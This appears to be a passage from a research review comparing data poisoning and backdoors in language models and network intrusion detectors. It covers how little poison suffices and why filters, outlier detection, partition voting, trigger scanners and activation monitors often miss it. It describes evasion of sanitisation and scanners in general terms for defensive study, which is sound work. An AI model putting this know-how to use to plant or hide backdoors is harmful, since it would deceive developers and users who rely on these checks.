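Existing theory doesn't settle how much poisoned data is needed. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) exactly solves a model of a single artificial neuron to find how strong a trigger must be when a share π of one class is poisoned. The required strength scales as π^(−1/2) for a linear classifier and as π^(−1/4) for a neuron that can learn a feature of its own. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 therefore requires a trigger ten times stronger for the linear classifier, but only about three times stronger for the neuron. The paper presents this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant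 poison count, but the match is inexact because the formula still predicts a weaker backdoor if clean data grows a hundredfold while the poison count and the trigger stay the same.

### A test on planted opinions

The planted brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiment offer a rough test of the hypothesis, since they have no trigger and concern well-known companies. The models were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so each model's size and poisoned share determine its number of poisoned tokens. The table pairs models that had similar numbers of poisoned tokens but poisoned shares that differed by a factor of ten. The figures are shifts towards the attacker's choice before fine-tuning, in percentage points.

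| Poisoned tokens | At the higher share | At a tenth of that share |
|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million parameters, 0.01%: +9.5 | 709 million parameters, 0.001%: +11.1 |
| About 560,000 | 150 million parameters, 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3 billion parameters, 0.001%: +11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million parameters, 0.1%: +18.6 | 709 million parameters, 0.01%: +17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million parameters, 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3 billion parameters, 0.01%: +18.7 |

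These results give little support to the hypothesis, at least in its simple form, that the poisoned share of the training data decides the outcome. If it did, the right-hand column should be much lower than the left. It is lower in three of the four rows, but only the second row shows a sizeable gap. Across all the models, the amount of poisoned data predicts the shift fairly well, while the share predicts it badly.

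It isn't refuted either, because the models in the right-hand column are about ten times larger. If larger models learn more from each example, as Bowen and colleagues found, that could hide the effect of dilution. In the last two rows, the shifts are also close to the highest seen at any dose, which leaves little room for a difference. Unpoisoned web pages may also rarely compare Citroën with Renault in the way the test questions do, in which case they would have done little to counter these opinions.

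One result on subliminal learning fits the hypothesis better. According to Clarke and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found that a teacher model's trait nearly stopped passing to the student model when a quarter of the training data came from another teacher without the trait. The trait had no trigger, so the second teacher's data contradicted it directly. A cleaner test would be to plant the same belief in models of one size, keep the number of poisoned documents fixed, and vary only the number of accurate pages on the subject.

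### Backdoors and averages

An attacker needed 5% to 15% of traffic to poison Kloft and Laskov's detector, compared with 250 documents for a language model. This contrast may have more to do with the kind of attack than with the difference between text and traffic, so it doesn't establish that language models are far easier to poison. The attack on the language model plants a response to a rare trigger, while the attack on the detector shifts an average to which every honest data point contributes.

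| | Backdoor | Shifted average or general damage |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Worked with 0.1% of training points poisoned, in some tests | Share decides, for a detector that averages |
| Language models | Count decides, in most tests | Damage follows a power law in the share |

The bottom right cell comes from Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They pretrained language models with various shares of poison and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. If a share ε of the data is poisoned, training minimises

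(1 − ε) L_clean + ε L_poison

If the losses on clean and poisoned data are both smooth, a small poisoned share ε shifts the optimal weights by a distance proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so the damage to it should grow as ε². The measured damage did follow a power of ε, but the exponent wasn't a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training. The formula includes only the share of poisoned data, not the amount, but the experiment alone doesn't show that share is what matters. Each poisoned model was compared with a clean model trained on the same number of tokens, so the amount and share of poison rose together.

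Halder and colleagues built a simpler model to explain the odd exponents, and it behaves in both ways. The model has many quantities to learn, and each training example gives information about only one of them. The learner cuts off values above a limit τ, and the attacker sends values near that limit. If every quantity has plenty of clean examples, they dilute the poison and the damage is proportional to (ετ)². If each quantity has only a few, one poisoned example can overwhelm them, and the damage is proportional to ετ². With ε = 0.001 and τ = 10, ignoring constants, the damage is 0.0001 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A rare trigger is a bit like a quantity with no clean examples, although nothing in their model corresponds to a trigger.

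An image classifier also points towards the kind of attack as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits between 0 and 4, labelled them all as 7, and fine-tuned a small network on them along with correctly labelled digits from other classes. Afterwards the patch nearly always turned a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 into a 7, whether or not the training set also included 9,000 clean digits of those kinds. This is an ordinary classifier with no language in it, and diluting the poison did nothing to protect the digits the attacker had targeted. (On digits the attacker had never poisoned, adding the clean data made the backdoor six times as effective.)

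The top left cell of the table is the hardest to interpret. The clean-label attack on network flows succeeded at small shares of small datasets, which doesn't show whether it would work on a busy network with a thousand times more clean traffic. The direct test would be to plant a fixed number of poisoned flows in a traffic classifier's training set and keep adding clean ones. Whether the backdoor still worked would show if traffic and text are alike in this respect.

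## Finding and removing poisoned data

How well a defence has to work depends on whether the attacker needs to poison a certain share of the data or a fixed number of examples. An operator whose detector averages its traffic only has to limit the influence of a small poisoned share, and can do so by using medians (as ANTIDOTE does) or halting updates when false alarms rise. A developer whose model could learn a backdoor from 250 documents has to find most of those 250 among billions. Most defences look for poisoned data before training, and each relies on an assumption about how that data differs from the rest.

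### Detectors trained on different hours

An intruder who is inside a network while the operator records training traffic is probably not attacking the whole time. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues built a defence on this assumption in *Casting out Demons* (2008). They cut 300 hours of a server's traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small anomaly detector on each. The 100 detectors then voted on whether each packet from the next 100 hours was abnormal, and the researchers trained the final detector only on packets that few of them had flagged.

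Let V be the largest share of "abnormal" votes a packet can get and still stay in the training data, and let N be the share of slices that contain a certain attack. If the detectors trained on the other slices recognise the attack as abnormal, the vote removes it when

1 − N > V

With V = 0.35, that works as long as the attack appears in fewer than 65% of the slices.

The table shows how many attack packets one detector, Anagram, caught on three servers. For the last column, Cretu and colleagues added the same attack packet to every slice and to the final detector's data.

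| Server | No cleaning | Cleaning by vote | Cleaning by vote, attack in every slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First web server | 0% | 100% | 29% |
| Second web server | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Mailing-list server | 0% | 100% | 36% |

A second detector, Payl, improved less, for instance from 40% to 61% on the second web server. The test traffic contained only 70 to 99 known attack packets per server, and nobody could check for attacks the researchers had not recognised.

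The defence works better against contamination than against poisoning. An intruder who doesn't know about the detector has no reason to spread an attack over weeks, but an attacker using Boiling Frog or another gradual method does so deliberately. Cretu and colleagues suggest that organisations share their models of abnormal traffic, since an attacker would struggle to target every organisation at once.

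A language-model developer could compare successive crawls of the web in a similar way. A Wikipedia edit that lasts ten minutes or a domain that changes owners may show up as a difference between two crawls. But web pages often stay online for years, so a planted comment that nobody deletes persists just as legitimate text does. Developers would also gain less from sharing information, because they all crawl the same web.

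The comparison might work better against Poison Fountain, which generates new text for every request. Zhang and colleagues found 14 captures of its feed in Common Crawl, and all were different. But a news site's front page also changes between visits, and nobody seems to have measured how well the comparison distinguishes such pages from Poison Fountain's feed.

### Testing what an example does

Reject On Negative Impact, the 2008 defence for SpamBayes, screens messages by measuring their effect on the filter. It trains the filter on 20 messages, then on the same 20 plus the suspect one, and compares how the two versions classify 50 other messages. It does this with five different samples. Adding a dictionary-attack message reduced the number of correctly delivered messages by an average of at least 6.8. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cut-off separated the two.

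A single message can visibly change a filter trained on 21 messages, but not one trained on a million. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues point out in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) that retraining for every example also soon takes too much computation.

Even with unlimited computing power, the method would probably fail on a language-model backdoor. If 250 documents plant the backdoor, removing any one of them hardly changes the model, because the other 249 remain. The method would also need held-out text that contains the trigger, which only the attacker knows. The focused attack on SpamBayes escaped detection for a similar reason.

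### Removing outliers

Outlier removal takes less computation because it uses only the examples themselves. Paudice and colleagues measure how far each new example lies from trusted examples with the same label and discard it if the distance exceeds a threshold. They tested this on simple classifiers, against an attack that calculates the most damaging examples without regard to how unusual they look.

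Poisoned examples equal to 20% of the clean training set raised a spam filter's error from 11% to 20%, and outlier removal brought it back to about 12%. When the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, poisoning raised the error from 4% to 39%, and outlier removal reduced it to 7%. Flipped labels were harder to spot, and in one test of them on spam, outlier removal lowered the error only from 18.0% to 14.9%.

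Paudice and colleagues describe the trusted data as a small fraction of what a system collects, but in their experiments the trusted set was as large as the training set (200 emails each in one case, 800 digits each in the other). Someone with that much trusted data could train on it instead. The defence makes more sense if a small trusted set can screen a much larger untrusted one, but these tests don't show that it can.

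An attacker can also design poisoned data to get past the filter. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents three attacks that evade several common kinds of outlier detector. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. Many older attacks failed against the same detectors, so testing against older attacks may make outlier removal look much more effective than it is.

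Perplexity is a common measure of how odd a text is to a language model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests a perplexity filter on poison hidden in training data that promises better benchmark scores. The filter, set to flag at most 5% of clean examples, caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in two others, which is worse than flagging 5% of all examples at random.

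The filter failed because the poisoned examples were less surprising than the clean ones. In a set of tweets, their median perplexity was 59, compared with 233 for clean tweets. A second test ranked examples by the model's loss on the answers, after some training on the poisoned data. In two of the three datasets, every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one, so a developer who discarded the examples with the lowest loss would have found the poison easily. But in Wan and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned examples had a noticeably high loss early in training, so a developer has to know whether to remove high-loss or low-loss examples, and at what point in training to do it.

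Other filters for fine-tuning data have done no better against recent attacks. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones from a maths dataset and screened them with three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge. In most settings, these methods found none of the poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary maths exercises.

Draganov and colleagues found that two such filters, a count of unusual words and a language-model judge, caught every poisoned example from an older attack that inserts a conspicuous trigger word. Neither flagged more than 6% of the researchers' own poisoned examples, about the same rate at which it flagged clean data. The researchers tried 11 data defences in all, including a classifier trained on samples of the poison it had to find. Even that classifier stopped only one of four versions of the attack.

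### Poison that clusters

Network traffic gives a defender some advantages that text doesn't. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, by some of the researchers who designed the clean-label attack on network flows, bases its defense on that attack's requirements. The trigger must change features that matter to the classifier, and the poisoned points must be labeled "benign". The poisoned points should also resemble one another because they share a trigger.

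The defence first uses a decision tree to pick the four most important of about 1,100 features, then groups the benign-labelled points by their values on those four. An attacker who wants to stay hidden adds few points, so the largest group is probably clean. The defence trains a classifier on that group and all the malicious points, then measures its loss on every other group. It adds the 5% of groups with the lowest loss to the training set, retrains the classifier, and repeats until the training set includes 80% of the groups. Poisoned groups tend to have high loss, so most of them end up in the remaining 20%.

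The operator can discard those leftover groups or patch them by replacing the values of their most important features with values from accepted points. The table gives results for a gradient-boosted classifier on CTU-13 botnet traffic, averaged over two versions of the attack and five runs.

| Training points poisoned | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, groups discarded | Attack success, groups patched | F1, discarded | F1, patched |
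|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51% | 0% | 0% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 0.5% | 86% | 6% | 11% | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 88% | 0.2% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 2% | 86% | 0% | 9% | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 80% | 0% | 11% | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Discarding nearly always stops the attack, but its effect on ordinary accuracy is unpredictable. The F1 score falls to 0.86 or 0.87 in two of the rows, presumably because some of the discarded traffic was clean and useful. Patching gives steadier scores but lets a little more of the attack through.

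On malware files, discarding cut the attack's success rate from 25–99% to 6–21%. Patching failed, and when 2% of the files were poisoned, the attack worked slightly better with patching than with no defence.

An attacker who knows about the defence could build the trigger partly from unimportant features, so that the poisoned points no longer group together. The researchers expect this would also weaken the attack, but didn't test it. The stealthier trigger from the original study, designed to blend in with normal traffic, already got more of its points past the defence.

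Little of this carries over to pretraining. Text has no short list of features that a trigger must change, and no "benign" label to narrow the search. Half a million differently worded documents, like those in Hu and colleagues' experiment, may not form one recognisable group. The defence also trains about 16 classifiers in succession, which is easy with decision trees but infeasible with a frontier model.

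### A guarantee that counts examples

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits how many classifiers' votes poisoned examples can change, without trying to find them. A hash function, which turns an example's content into a number by a fixed rule, assigns each training example to one of k groups. A separate classifier trains on each group, and the class with the most votes wins.

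An inserted example lands in only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the gap between them closes by two. The answer is therefore safe from any n insertions or deletions as long as

n ≤ (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner. Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote 700 to 300. Then 199 inserted examples cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. With 200, the vote could end in a 500–500 tie. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting one example and inserting another.

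According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on a model that never saw the poison. This condition can fail, as it did when the stealthy trigger for network flows often fooled an unpoisoned neural network.

The guarantee is expressed as a number of poisoned examples, so it stays the same if the clean data grows tenfold and the votes don't change. On handwritten digits, it covered at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions. On CIFAR-10, it covered half of the test images against only nine insertions, using 250 classifiers that each learned from about 200 pictures and often disagreed. Levine and Feizi got better results against attackers who can only flip labels, because every classifier could then learn from all the pictures without their labels.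 That version withstood more than 300 flips on CIFAR-10.

The method may be close to the best possible. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, no defence can beat the method by more than a constant factor, provided the classifiers learn from data as efficiently as possible. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation* nevertheless rules out certified defences for security products because they cause too many mistakes and because a dataset with few malicious examples doesn't divide well into hundreds of groups.

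Splitting the training data works even worse for pretraining. Protecting against 250 inserted documents takes at least 500 models, even if they would all otherwise agree. If a corpus of ten trillion tokens is divided among them, each gets 20 billion, enough for a model with one billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Training 500 such models would take much less compute than one frontier run, but their combined vote wouldn't match a frontier model. Larger models would each have too little data, and every answer would require running all 500.

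Votes on text would also be close, because an ensemble of language models would have to vote on each token, and many tokens have several good candidates. If one word in a paragraph wins by 260 votes to 240, about ten poisoned documents could change it and everything that follows.

### What web filters look at

Developers already filter web text, though mostly to improve quality. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the public filters for pretraining data also remove poison. They took the poisoned examples from three published attacks, paired each with its clean original, and ran both through the filters. The shares of poisoned and clean examples that survived never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests they were equal. A rare trigger word made film reviews slightly more likely to fail a perplexity filter, but the public pipelines don't use that kind of filter.

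Learned quality filters can keep poisoned text at a higher rate than ordinary web text. One public quality classifier would keep 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. Most of the poisoned text imitates technical documentation, which such classifiers score highly. A much simpler rule, which requires most words on a page to contain a letter, removed more of it. But that rule also removes real documentation, and FineWeb's filters kept only 0.3% of a sample of documentation from seven open-source projects.

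Deduplication works against an attacker who repeats one text many times. It reduced 179 captured pages from one crawler trap to 55. It removed only 16 of 525 pages from Poison Fountain and Nepenthes, which generate fresh text. Since a language model can easily reword a false claim, deduplication is unlikely to stop a deliberate attacker for long.

Provenance checks trace where a text came from. Cryptographic hashes can't reveal that a file was already bad when it was hashed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers read the forums where opponents of AI announce their tools, since Reddit posts had disclosed all three of the sites whose output reached Common Crawl. Those sites are easy to block, but blocking them does nothing about the poison that Graf and colleagues studied, which is posted in the comment sections of other people's reputable sites.

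An intrusion detector's operator can often trace poisoned data to its source more easily than a frontier AI developer can. Each flow has a source address, so if malware turns up on a machine, the operator can discard everything that machine sent. A developer who finds one poisoned comment on a forum usually can't tell which other users' comments to distrust.

Rewriting text with another model removes odd strings but leaves many fluent claims, and it only weakened Draganov and colleagues' poison.

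Outsiders cannot easily judge how far any of these results apply to frontier models. Zhang and colleagues tested only filters from public projects that publish their rules, not any company's proprietary system. They note that companies running commercial crawlers, including AI companies, do not disclose what those crawlers fetch or store. A company may well have checks for poison that outsiders have never been able to test.

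### Searching a finished model

If poisoned data gets into training, a developer can still look for a backdoor in the trained model. This is fairly simple with a list of possible triggers. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, tries each string on the list and ranks them by how often the bad behaviour follows. The true trigger ranked first wherever the backdoor worked well. Three methods that construct a trigger from the model's gradients never found it, and instead produced strings that jailbreak the model by another route, which could easily mislead an investigator.

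The model itself may supply the list of candidates, because models memorise some of their training data. Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, prompts a model to reproduce memorised text, looks for recurring strings, and checks how the model reacts to them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, on models with up to 14 billion parameters, the scanner identified 36 of 41 with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies each time, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of six models.

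*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes another method, which uses a statistic computed from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model, to pick out one token of the trigger from the whole vocabulary. It was right for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Against an attacker who had prepared for the scan, it was right for none of 16, and the preparation didn't weaken the backdoor. As with outlier removal, the success rate depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about the test.

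Most of these tools look for a short, fixed string. *BackFlush* (2026) criticizes several earlier detectors for this, because they work poorly on triggers that depend on meaning. The ordinary file path that triggered Hu and colleagues' agents would be hard to detect because it can appear in many forms.

Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a simple classifier, trained on the internal activity of deliberately backdoored models, that could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave, even without information about the trigger. Such a classifier might work as an alarm during use, but it may not generalise. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, an open model given a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Nine tokens of Latin make it switch from English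 to French. In its middle layers, the trigger's signal travels separately from the model's normal representation of its current language, so a monitor tracking that representation would miss it.

Questioning a model to detect poisoning gives mixed results. Draganov and colleagues used a second model to judge poisoned models' answers to direct questions about their preferences. The judge flagged all of these answers, but it also flagged 30% of the answers from a clean model. An automated auditing tool could hardly distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

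Several tools for image classifiers look for a class that inputs can reach suspiciously easily, but they don't suit an intrusion detector, which has only two classes. An operator could try to erase the backdoor by further training. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation* tested retraining the detector on wrong labels until it forgets everything, and then on clean data. With clean data equal to 5% of the training set, the attack's success rate fell from about 65% to 30%. With 1%, the defence failed, and even 10% didn't remove the backdoor completely. Clean data is expensive because experts have to verify the traffic.

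Training on clean data also weakens backdoors in language models, though Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived all of it. Developers have to do post-training anyway, so any protection it gives requires no extra work.

### What mistakes cost

Cleaning by vote made Anagram catch every known attack on the second web server, but raised the share of harmless packets that set off an alarm from 0.01% to 0.34%. Over the 100 hours of test traffic, false alarms rose from roughly 70 to 2,200. Checking them all at five minutes each would take more than 180 hours, so almost two people would have to work around the clock.

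Cretu and colleagues propose sending the flagged packets to an instrumented copy of the server, which automatically checks whether they do harm. A false alarm would then only delay a request. One such copy ran about 44 times slower than the original, so it couldn't process all the traffic, but it could process 0.34% of it.

A developer who filters web text can tolerate far more false alarms, since nobody has to investigate them. A filter that wrongly drops 0.1% of a billion documents loses a million, and the model will hardly be worse for it. Even losing 5% might be acceptable. The harm is greater if the mistakes are concentrated in one kind of text, as with the rule that removed nearly all the technical documentation. In post-training, an expert may have spent an hour on a single example, so wrongly dropping examples also wastes money.

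This tolerance helps only if the filter can recognise the 250 documents that matter. If it removes a share r of the poison, an attacker who needs 250 documents in the final corpus has to get

250 / (1 − r)

of them as far as the filter. A filter that catches 90% raises the number to 2,500, and the estimated 190,000 attempts at posting comments to 1.9 million. One that catches 2.8%, like the better result for the perplexity filter, raises it to 257. Dropping more clean documents doesn't fix this when the poison looks more ordinary than they do.

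False alarms become a serious problem again once the model is finished, because a developer who acts on one may have to repeat months of training, or at least spend weeks looking for a trigger that isn't there. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tests its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%.
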